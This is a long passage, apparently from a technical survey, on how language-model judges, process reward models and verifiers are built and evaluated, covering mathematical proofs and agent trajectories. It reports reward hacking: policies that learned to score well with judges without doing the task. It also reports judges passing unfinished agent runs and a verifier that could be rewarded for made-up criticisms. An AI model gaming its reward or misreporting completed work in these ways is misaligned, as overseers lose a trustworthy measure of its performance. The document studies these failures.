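ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematical examples, but it also beat judges that score immediately by 8% on a set of graduate-level science questions and by 4.5% on programming problems. Writing out checks therefore seems to help with other kinds of reasoning too.

Untrained reasoning models often failed as step judges because they never reached a usable verdict. Some solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Changing a few words in the instructions could move the F1 by 3 to 4 points. Training on a thousand examples raised the F1 of the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) by more than 70 points. So few examples can hardly have taught it enough mathematics to explain that gain, so it probably learned mainly to finish its checks and state a verdict in the required form.

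In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead trained a judge with reinforcement learning on rollout labels. They first taught the policy to divide its solutions into chunks that each have a single purpose, because line breaks often separate an equation from the sentence that explains it. One of their labelling rules compares how often continuations succeed when they start before a chunk and when they start after it. The judge writes an analysis of the chunk and receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label. They report that this judge assesses steps more accurately than judges trained by supervised learning.

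Xiong and colleagues' training was stable only when good and bad chunks were equally common. Under the any-success rule, 70.2% of the chunks from a small Qwen model counted as good, so a judge could get most of the reward by always answering "correct". They discarded good chunks until the labels were balanced.

But reasoning doesn't correct a wrong label. An estimate of a 60% success rate from 16 continuations has a standard error of about 12 points, so a sound chunk can be labeled a setback by chance. The judge is then rewarded only for rejecting that sound chunk.

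### Right verdicts for bad reasons

Even when the labels are correct, a reward based only on the verdict can't distinguish sound reasoning from luck. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 40 of 100 pairs and guesses on the other 60, getting half of those right. Training rewards all 70 correct verdicts equally, even though the judge's reasoning doesn't support 30 of them (43%).

Qiu and colleagues addressed this by testing whether another model can use the judge's criteria. After the judge, Proxy-GRM, writes its criteria and picks an answer, a second model, the proxy, receives the question, the image, both answers and the criteria, and makes its own choice. Proxy-GRM gets +1 or −1 for its own verdict, another +1 or −1 for the proxy's, and 0.5 for using the right format. The proxy doesn't change during this training.

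Qiu and colleagues compared a proxy trained to imitate a stronger model's assessments with one given further reinforcement learning that rewarded only its verdicts. Proxy-GRM reached 75.2% on VL-RewardBench with the first, 73.4% with the second and 72.2% with no proxy. They suspect that rewarding only verdicts makes a proxy follow the criteria less faithfully. This is plausible, but on about 1,250 pairs the difference between the 75.2% and 73.4% scores is only about one standard error.

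Judges that had played no part in the training also received the criteria. Qwen2.5-VL-32B picked the better answer in 40.0% of VL-RewardBench pairs when it used criteria written by the untrained 7B model. It reached 66.4% with criteria from Proxy-GRM trained without a proxy, and 66.8% with criteria from the proxy-trained version. For two other judges, the proxy added about 2 points. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came without the proxy, which suggests that training on verdicts can still produce criteria that other judges can use.

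But the test is flawed because Proxy-GRM writes its criteria after reading both answers, so the criteria can give away its verdict, for example by requiring a good answer to describe the bus as red. Another judge could then pick the right answer without looking at the image. The proxy also did little to narrow the gap between error types, since accuracy on reasoning pairs stayed near 60%.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, check the judge's criticisms directly. Their verifier reads a mathematical proof without a reference solution, lists any problems and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. At first its reward was

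1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the verifier's score and s is the score from human experts. If a proof has a fatal flaw, the verifier earns the full reward for a score of 0, even if every problem it lists is imaginary.

To prevent this, experts rated the verifier's critiques, and the team trained a second verifier on those ratings to check whether the listed problems exist and whether they justify the score. The team then multiplied the first verifier's reward by the second verifier's rating. The average rating of the first verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were no more accurate than before.

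A judge's reasons can thus improve a lot without any change in its verdicts. The true improvement may be smaller than measured, because the second verifier provided both the training reward and the final ratings, so the first verifier may partly have learned what the second accepts. Ratings by human experts would show how much of the gain is real.

The two verifiers together can also label new proofs. For each proof, the first writes many critiques, and the second votes several times on each critique that reports a problem. If the votes confirm enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If they confirm no reported problem, it gets 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. The procedure works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao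 and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgements.

### What repeated votes can fix

Asking a judge several times about each pair and taking the majority verdict removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. Li and colleagues tried this on VL-RewardBench. With seven verdicts instead of one, GPT-4o's average accuracy over the three categories rose from 60.3% to 62.7%. GPT-4o-mini's stayed about the same. With five verdicts instead of one, accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen2-VL-72B and 2.6 points for Molmo-72B.

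As with majority-vote labels, voting favours the most frequent verdict, even when it is wrong. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on four pairs out of ten, and 30% of the time on the other six. A single verdict is right 54% of the time on average, but the majority of five is right only 49% of the time, and accuracy falls towards 40% as more votes are added. The open models usually preferred the wrong answer on many VL-RewardBench pairs, which would explain why they lost accuracy.

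For judges that are right more often than wrong, votes seem to help most with reasoning. Extra votes add little when the judge doesn't know a fact. With 32 votes, the 8B version of J1 gained 6.6 points on MATH and 0.9 to 2.5 points on the other four subjects of PPE Correctness. The 70B version gained 2.1 points on MATH and less than one point on each of the others. R1-Reward also gained more on reasoning than on hallucination.

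Results on written proofs show where the benefit runs out. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares scores from Nvidia's Nemotron with human grades on 90 proofs. A single score per proof had a correlation of 0.563 with the human grades, and the mean of five scores had 0.726. If the repeated scores are statistically alike, the correlation for n scores is

rₙ = r₁ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × c)),

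where c is the correlation between two of the judge's own scores. The two results imply that c is about 0.5. However many scores one averages, the correlation then can't exceed r₁/√c, or about 0.79. Adding Gemini as a second judge raised it above 0.8, because the two models made partly different mistakes.

Different models still share many mistakes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested three inexpensive open models as judges of the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. The proofs are attempts at 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. Each judge saw a reference solution. A grade of 6 or more counts as a pass, and the experts passed 341 proofs and failed 659. The last column of the table is calculated from the published percentages.

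| Judge or rule | Share of its passes that experts also passed | Share of experts' passes that it passed | Failed proofs it wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% | 63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 88.9% | 120 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 95.3% | 183 |
| At least two of the three pass it | 74.4% | 91.2% | 107 |
| All three pass it | 85.5% | 77.7% | 45 |

If the models' mistakes were independent, all three would wrongly pass the same proof in only about 3 cases, but this happened in 45. Some of these cases may be borderline, because the judges could only give grades of 0, 1, 6 or 7, and a proof that experts graded 5 counts as failed. Still, about one in seven unanimous passes is wrong. Requiring unanimity makes sense when a false pass would do serious harm, although it rejects 22% of the good proofs, compared with 9% under majority voting.

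Shao and colleagues used an even stricter rule when they searched for proofs of competition problems. They revised a pool of candidate proofs until one passed all 64 checks by their own model, or for at most 16 rounds. If each check independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, a flawed proof passes all 64 only about 0.1% of the time. But repeating the check doesn't help if the model never notices that kind of flaw. The rule worked well in practice, with experts confirming complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and giving the system 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition.

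Disagreement between judges can also help identify the type of error. *VERDICT* (Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026) asks three judges different questions about a reasoning step: whether the image supports it, whether it follows logically and whether it is relevant. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 have the same average as three scores of 0.7, but the low logic score might indicate a bad inference from a correctly read chart.

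Their method moves each judge's score towards the average of the other two:

sᵢ = (average of the other adjusted scores + λᵢ × original score) / (1 + λᵢ).

A larger λᵢ keeps a judge closer to its original score. With the chosen values, judge scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 become about 0.80, 0.55 and 0.77. The method rejects this step because the adjusted scores are still too far apart, but accepts the step with three scores of 0.7. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, choosing steps this way raised accuracy by up to 5.95% over the base model and never lowered it. The method can't help when all three judges misread the image in the same way.

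### References, code and formal proof

A reference answer reduces how much the judge has to work out. If the reference says that Iceland had 320,000 visitors, the judge can reject 440,000 without calculating anything. But the reference doesn't show which step was wrong, and if a solution uses a different method, the judge still has to check its steps independently.

References make small judges more competitive with frontier models. With references, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts' pass or fail decisions on 87.5% of 200 proofs sampled from IMO-GradingBench. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5%, a difference within sampling error, and cost about 100 times as much. Grayzel contrasts this with a 2026 study by Naik and colleagues, in which judges had no reference and the cheap ones were about 10% less accurate than frontier models.

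A judge that can run code doesn't have to do calculations itself. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces TIR-Judge, which is trained with reinforcement learning to write and run code while it judges. It beat strong reasoning judges without tools by up to 6.4% when scoring single answers and 7.7% when comparing pairs. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to single steps, with a judge that reasons and runs code before each verdict. They report that it clearly outperformed earlier process reward models after training on only 23,000 examples.

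A judge that runs code will get the arithmetic right, but it can still choose the wrong calculation. If it makes the same mistake as the model in the Iceland example and runs 400,000 × (1 + 0.6 − 0.5), the program returns 440,000 and appears to confirm the wrong answer.

Symbolic checks can test whether a step follows from earlier ones. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) translates each step into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A solver then adds the negation of the step's claim to the facts established so far. If this leads to a contradiction, the step follows. Otherwise, the solver can produce a concrete counterexample for people to check.

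Translation is the weak point and caused 20.1% of cases to fail before any correction. To catch these errors, Cui and colleagues have a model translate each step in two ways and compare the results. If a failure disappears after a harmless rewording, they attribute it to the translation rather than the reasoning. After three rounds of feedback, hardly any of the detected translation errors remained. But the same model writes both translations, so it can misunderstand a step the same way twice.

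On 240 cases checked by people, SymDiag reached an F1 of 70.7% at telling sound chains of thought from flawed ones. It beat a judge based on the same model that used no solver, with especially large leads on logic and general reasoning. The score is still far from perfect even though the solver itself follows exact rules. (This F1 covers whole chains and isn't comparable with the first-error F1 on ProcessBench.)

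Formal proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee. If a proof compiles in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, every step follows from the axioms and definitions, so small error rates no longer multiply as the proof gets longer. However, Lean does not check whether the formal statement has the intended meaning. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean if the numbers are natural numbers, so a careless choice of number type can change a theorem's meaning.

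*Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines this problem by having models translate mathematical statements into Lean. A translation counts as faithful only if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate its meaning at least 9 out of 10. In one audit, this rule matched human judgements on 54 of 59 statements (91.5%, 95% confidence interval 82% to 96%). Comparing two statements is a much smaller task than checking a long proof, but the two judges can still make the same mistakes.

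### Grading written proofs

Most proofs are still written in ordinary language, and the newest studies show that models grade them fairly well when they have a reference. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) took six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and injected errors into correct solutions. Experts then graded the resulting 48 proofs from 0 to 7. The study measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises the square of the difference between grades, so a four-point difference counts 16 times as much as a one-point difference.

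Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 without a reference solution and a marking scheme, and every model stayed below 0.70 with them. Some smaller models, including GPT-5-mini, did better without this material. They often couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

The gap between the best models and the experts is uncertain because it was measured on only 48 proofs. The models named in these studies, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The difference between grading with and without a reference is more informative, because it compares the same models on the same proofs.

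Judges most often err by grading too high. When Ospanov and colleagues asked for a single grade with the reference available, Gemini 3 Pro graded 1.35 points too high on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Kimi K2.5 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 0.69 points too low. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark of graph theory problems, human experts accepted none of the proofs by Llama 3.3 70B when it answered without step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o, the judge, accepted 9%, apparently because it was more lenient on short proofs that sounded plausible. The judge accepted 82% of GPT-5's proofs and the experts 81%.

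Graders can also use the scale differently. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* reports that Gemini 2.5 gave grades 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 on the same proofs. The older model gave partial credit where the newer one gave zero, but was more reluctant to give full marks. Human grades were closer to the newer model's. If a developer changes the judge halfway through a comparison, an apparent improvement in the proofs may just be a change in grading.

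Asking the judge to defend each possible grade can help. In MABGrader, a method by Ospanov and colleagues, a model writes a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and then rates how fair each justification is. An algorithm allocates more ratings to the grades that look most promising or have few ratings so far. With a reference, Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with experts rose from 0.45 under majority voting to 0.63, and Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained only 0.02. The method doesn't work without a reference and a marking scheme.

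Training also helped mainly when the judge had a reference. Ospanov and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on proofs with automatically injected errors, using examples with and without references. With a reference, the smaller model's agreement with experts rose from 0.02 to 0.35, and the larger model's rose from 0.36 to 0.47. Without one, agreement remained close to chance, moving from 0.06 to 0.07 for the smaller model and from −0.11 to 0.06 for the larger one. The training data included problems from the same olympiad, so the gains on new problems could be smaller.

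## Judging long agent trajectories

A marking scheme lists what a judge should find in a finished proof, but few agent tasks come with anything comparable, and several end results may be acceptable. An agent that books a table or repairs a spreadsheet may take a hundred steps, and its trajectory mixes screenshots, tool outputs and the agent's own comments. Some mistakes do no harm because the agent notices and corrects them, while others, such as sending an email to the wrong person, can't be undone.

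A judge of a long agent trajectory can decide whether the task succeeded, find the step that caused a failure, or assess whether a decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time. The answers can differ. An agent can make sound decisions throughout and still fail the task because it reaches a login page and has no password.

### A failed shopping run

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put a box of Cocoa Puffs in the shopping cart and reported that it had found the cereal, but it never placed the order. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, passed the run, writing that the agent had purchased the cereal.

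Suppose the agent had also looked at only the first of three pages of cereals, and a cheaper box with a character was on the third. (This part is invented.) The judge would then need different evidence for different checks:

- From the final screen, it can check whether there is an order confirmation, which box is in the cart, and whether the cart contains anything the user didn't ask for.
- From a single step, it can check whether the box shows a character, whether the price in the agent's notes matches the page, and whether a click hit the intended button.
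- Only by following the plan across steps can it check whether the agent saw every page before calling this box the cheapest, and where it lost sight of the instruction to buy.

A judge can fail this run from the final screen alone but couldn't pass a run that way, because an order confirmation for Cocoa Puffs looks the same whether or not a cheaper box exists. No single screenshot shows the two pages that the agent never opened, just as no single step in a proof shows a missing case.

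### Deciding whether the task succeeded

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 trajectories from four models on five sets of web tasks. Experts recorded whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or repeated actions without making progress. Where two experts labelled the same runs, they agreed on success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 AI judges had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed.

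The hand-written checks that come with the tasks made the opposite mistake. Their precision was 83.8%, but they passed only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. In one case, the agent answered in a full sentence that the closest national park was Acadia, and the check rejected the answer because only the park's name was accepted.

Both kinds of error can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, one of the five sets, experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%, but the hand-written checks put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, 29.5% to 25.6%. The GPT-4o judge also put Qwen2.5-VL ahead, 52.6% to 50.0%.

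Judges did far worse on side effects. One version of the GPT-4o-mini judge flagged 70.8% of the runs that had side effects, but only 7.2% of the runs it flagged had any.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 mostly newer judges on 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Each judge received the text of the whole run and the last five screenshots. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best, judging 89.7% of the runs correctly.

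On a subset of 284 hard runs, most of which the annotators had disagreed on, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%. About 70% of these runs are failures, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have scored about the same. The judges averaged 52%.

The most common mistake of every judge tested was accepting an unfinished task, as in the cereal run. Such mistakes made up two thirds of all wrong verdicts. Overall, the judges wrongly passed three runs for every one they wrongly failed, though the ratio was about two to one for the strongest judges.

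A more elaborate procedure seems to reduce this bias. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) have a model write a list of criteria before it sees the run, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. The model then rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. For the cereal run, a criterion about comparing prices would lead the model to examine the results pages even if they came fifty steps before the end. A separate pass checks for side effects.

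Rosset and colleagues report that this system passes almost no failed runs, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two earlier judges. It agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. But in the configurations they list, the new system runs on GPT-5.2 and the earlier ones on GPT-4o and o4-mini, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model.

### What the judge reads

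Judges accept unfinished tasks partly because they rely on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts and actions from the input, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Removing only the thoughts lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts.

Changing which screenshots the judge saw made little difference to its accuracy. Showing the last three instead of the last five, or the first one and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a point, and varying the number from one to sixteen produced no trend. These changes did flip 5% to 7% of verdicts, but rerunning the same judge on the same input with some randomness in its sampling flips 6% to 9%. The flips largely cancel out in an average score. They matter more in training, where each verdict becomes the label for one run.

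Lù and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o-mini. Its precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot and 60.7% with only the agent's reasoning and actions. Adding a text version of the final page to the screenshot lowered precision to 62.1%. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this claim.

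This doesn't mean screenshots are useless, since every judge in the test that varied the number of screenshots saw at least one. The results of Rosset and colleagues suggest that how a judge searches the screenshots matters more than how many it receives. On OSWorld, an older benchmark of desktop tasks, judges' accuracy fell from 76% to 57% on runs of more than 16 steps. Sun and colleagues say this is because the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task was completed. But on their own benchmark, showing up to sixteen brought no clear improvement, so missing screenshots probably don't fully explain the drop.

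### More thinking and more judges

Sun and colleagues also ran four judges with more thinking. The weakest, Qwen3-VL-8B, gained 2.8 points. Qwen3.5-397B gained 0.9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 0.4, or about four runs out of 1,019. The weakest judge had more mistakes to correct, but the extra thinking also eliminated a larger share of them, about 12% compared with 4% for the strongest judge.

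In mathematics, by contrast, reasoning before the verdict gave judges a large advantage, because they could work out the correct result themselves. A judge of the cereal run can't work out the prices on a page the agent never opened.

Adding more judges helps little because they share many mistakes, as the graders of written proofs do. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. Cohen's kappa between the top judges is about 0.71, so if about half of their verdicts are passes, two of them disagree on roughly 14% of runs. If each is wrong on 11% of runs, both are wrong on about 4%, three times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

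On 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict. Sun and colleagues take this as a reason to weight judges by their confidence instead of counting votes. But the figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a pool of just two judges, one that passes every run and one that fails every run, would reach 100%. Some of the 27 judges do pass nearly every run.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

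*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step. They marked the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Taken literally, this definition makes almost any early mistake decisive, because it also assumes that every later action is correct. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious mistake. In the extended cereal example, that is arguably the decision to stop after the first page, since the agent would have bought the wrong box even if it had placed the order. However, the mistake visible on the final screen is the missing order.

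Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the judge in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. They ran each method with and without the correct answer to the user's question. The table shows the percentage of logs in which the judge identified the right step. The short logs come from automatically generated systems and have at most 10 steps, while the long ones come from a hand-built system and have 5 to 130.

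| Method | Short logs, with answer | Short logs, without | Long logs, with answer | Long logs, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Without the correct answer, all three methods did worse than guessing on short logs. Providing the answer raised accuracy by 10 points for the step-by-step method and 7 for repeated halving. Zhang and colleagues write that it helped in every case, but their figures show two small exceptions and one tie. On long logs the differences amount to one run, so there is no evidence either way. A judge with the correct answer can see that the run went wrong, but still has to trace the mistake through dozens of steps.

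The judge did better on less precise questions. It named the responsible agent in more than half of the runs when it read the whole log at once. On long logs, its guess was within five steps of the correct step 43% of the time. All three methods identified which agent in the hand-built system caused the most failures, which may be enough to tell a developer what to fix first.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge can find every error in a run and name its type. Software experts marked 841 errors in 148 logs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it got both location and type right for only 18.3% of errors on research questions and 5.0% on software repairs. When only location counted, it was right for 54.6% of the errors on research questions. Length was part of the problem, because the software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens (word fragments) and three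 of the eight models couldn't process them.

Whether an error is local or in the plan doesn't fully explain how well models detect it. Nearly all models scored an F1 of zero at recognising that an agent had lost track of earlier information or instructions. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70 on goal drift, higher than its score on formatting errors. Some error types have very few examples, so individual scores may be unreliable.

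These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can probably locate errors better. Comparing several attempts at the same task may also help. *ExComm* (2026) reports that when four agents worked on a problem in parallel, 67% to 71.5% of their intermediate errors contradicted another agent's beliefs. The method looks for these contradictions and uses tools to check which side is right. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it averaged 46.2% accuracy on mathematics and research questions, compared with 40.5% for the best alternative. But three AI critics sorted the errors used to calculate the share that involved contradictions, so that figure may leave out errors the critics overlooked. Agents also can't safely run in parallel if each might send an email or place an order.

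### Judging a decision by what the agent knew

The outcome of a run is a poor guide to the quality of its individual steps. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as trying a valid web address that is unavailable. On one of the four task sets, 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were helpful, and on another, 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were wrong.

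Experts agreed with each other on 89.1% of steps. Three strong models from late 2025 agreed with the final labels only 67% to 72% of the time, even though the experts had seen those models' labels as a guide. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models and found that judges labeled steps helpful too often and had trouble telling exploration from error.

Counting good steps can also make a weak agent look better than it is. The smallest agent in the study completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of helpful steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so had less chance to compound its mistakes. Fan and colleagues therefore also measure whether a judge finds the first error.

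*ToolPRMBench* (2026) collects 987 single decisions by tool-using agents. For one of its sources, a step counts as wrong if the agent chooses the wrong tool, enters the wrong parameters, misinforms the user, skips a milestone, or reaches one out of order. A judge can often check the parameters from the step and the request, but it has to follow the plan to notice a skipped milestone.

A sensible step that rests on an earlier mistake is harder to judge. Suppose an agent misreads a price and later picks the product that is cheapest according to its notes. Fan and colleagues would mark the later choice wrong too, along with everything else that depends on the misreading until the agent corrects it. Rosset and colleagues try to penalise the misreading only once, which is closer to judging whether each decision was sound when the agent made it. A judge trained on one set of labels would seem inaccurate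 when tested on the other.

Rosset and colleagues also give separate scores for conduct and outcome. The conduct score is

points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply. Suppose a list of criteria for the cereal task gives 5 points for finding the right box, 1 for putting it in the cart and 4 for ordering it. An agent that finds the right box but stops at the cart scores 0.6. If the shop demands a login that the user didn't provide, an agent that gets equally far scores 1.0. Both runs fail on outcome. A developer who trained an agent on outcomes alone would penalise both equally.

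### Perception, planning and safety

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin et al., 2025) makes it possible to check whether judges of agents are also better at perception than at reasoning. It has 1,136 pairs of responses to a single step, and the judge has to pick the better response in each pair. In perception pairs, the responses say where a button is or which objects a picture shows. In planning pairs, they give the next action or a travel plan. Safety pairs involve deceptive pop-ups and dangerous household situations. The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the twelve judges tested.

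| Judge | Perception | Planning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.5 | 58.8 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 73.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.1 | 64.7 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4 | 69.6 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 57.5 | 51.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 69.1 | 60.1 | 34.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 71.2 | 22.4 |

Most judges score slightly higher on perception than on planning. Men and colleagues used three small models to filter out easy pairs, and those models then scored 8 to 31 points lower on planning than on perception. Excluding those three models, the average gap is only 2 points, and both GPT-4o models do better on planning. GPT-4o is weak at locating items on a web page, where it scores 57.0%, but that is a different skill from noticing that a description mentions an object that isn't there.

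In the three model families in the table, the larger version was more accurate than the smaller one by an average of 10 points on perception and 9 on planning. On safety, the larger version did worse in every family, although with only 182 safety pairs, each of these differences could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the safe response to a deceptive pop-up only 15% of the time. Men and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of training on agent safety. All twelve judges are general-purpose models, so the comparison doesn't show what training them as judges would change.

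The order is reversed on the hard runs in *OSReward*, where judges were worst at rejecting runs with perception errors, better with errors in carrying out an action, and best with errors in planning or reasoning. Sun and colleagues explain that a bad plan is visible in the agent's text, while a misread screen is not. However, the judges only had to reject the run, not find the error. Planning and reasoning errors are also far more common; annotators found them in 86% of all failed runs.

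Sun and colleagues then trained a judge on about 97,000 examples labelled by agreement among strong judges, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning aimed mainly at failed runs that look successful. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. The model caught 86.0% of failed runs, up from 59.9%, but passed 86.6% of successful ones, down from 98.9%.

The judge's accuracy on the hard runs rose by 20.8 points, from 39.4% to 60.2%. Much of this gain came from the judge becoming stricter, which raises accuracy on a set where most runs are failures. The average of its accuracies on failed and successful runs rose by only 6.0 points, from 55.9% to 61.9%. Sun and colleagues say the reinforcement learning mainly changed which mistakes the judge made, rather than how many.

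These scores combine all types of failure, so they don't show whether the judge improved faster on perception than on planning. Annotators have already labelled the errors in every failed run, so comparing the share of each type of failure caught before and after training would show this.

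## Deciding what to trust an uneven judge with

A developer who knows what share of each type of error a judge catches can estimate how many of each type it will miss. Suppose a batch of answers contains 50 perception errors and 50 reasoning errors, each in a different answer. If the judge catches 90% of the perception errors and 55% of the reasoning errors, then on average 5 perception errors and 22.5 reasoning errors remain. The total falls from 100 to 27.5, but reasoning errors now make up 82% of it, up from 50%.

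The ratio of reasoning errors to perception errors changes by the ratio of the two miss rates. If dᵣ and dₚ are the shares of reasoning and perception errors the judge catches, then

ratio after = ratio before × (1 − dᵣ) / (1 − dₚ) = 1 × 0.45 / 0.10 = 4.5.

The share of reasoning errors can rise even as the output improves. If the judge caught 95% of the perception errors, 25 errors would remain, and 90% of them would be reasoning errors. The kind of checking that helps would change, because a reviewer who compares numbers with charts would find few errors in the filtered batch.

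An overall catch rate doesn't show how much the judge's performance varies by error type. Here the overall rate is 72.5%, but if the policy's next batch had 20 perception errors and 80 reasoning errors, the same judge would catch only 62 of the 100.

Running the filter again helps only if the judge misses different errors each time. If its misses were random, a second pass would leave about 0.5 perception errors and 10 reasoning errors.

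### When the verdicts train the policy

Unlike filtering, training on the judge's verdicts changes the policy. Suppose the policy receives a reward of 1 when the judge passes its answer, and the judge passes 95% of flawless answers. Avoiding a perception error then raises the expected reward from 0.10 to 0.95, while avoiding a reasoning error raises it from 0.45 to 0.95. Training should make both kinds of error rarer, but it gives the policy a stronger incentive to avoid perception errors.

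How far the imbalance grows depends on which reasoning errors the judge misses. Training still discourages every kind if the misses are random. But if the judge always misses the same kinds, training doesn't discourage those, and the policy might even make them more often, for example if a flawed shortcut produces a tidier argument that the judge scores higher.

This is an inference from how the reward works. The experiments that follow didn't measure how a policy's perception and reasoning errors changed when it was trained on an uneven judge. They do show that a policy's reward from a judge can keep rising without the policy getting better at its task, and that testing the judge beforehand may not reveal the problem.

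Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges on scores from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against these judges and had the larger model grade the results. Every policy trained with a judge that scored immediately ended up exploiting it, earning high scores from that judge while its grades from the larger model fell. A bigger judge of this kind only delayed the exploitation.

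Policies trained with reasoning judges also earned high grades from the larger model, provided the judges had first learned to imitate its reasoning, so by that measure reasoning judges produced better policies. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to score well with the judge without doing the task. One of them also did very well on a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the judge. A second AI judge therefore can't replace people reading some of the outputs.

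The judges' test scores gave little indication that policies would exploit the 14-billion-parameter immediate judge. Given grading criteria written by the larger model, it reached an agreement score of 89.7 with that model (100 is perfect), while the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 89.3.

A verifier can also help on one task and fail on another. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, had vision-language models write four answers to each question and a Gemini model score them. Training then taught the learner to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, this raised one learner's accuracy on new questions from 65% to 73%. On MMMU, which has college-level questions with images, accuracy rose by an average of 3.5 points on the training questions but fell by 1.4 points on new ones, so a developer who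 checked only the training questions would have missed the decline.

The fall is uncertain. It is an average over six combinations of learner and verifier, two of which improved. All six were tested on the same 200 questions, and by the unpaired formula used earlier, a change on 200 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the biggest fall. The result is stronger evidence that the gains didn't carry over than that training did damage.

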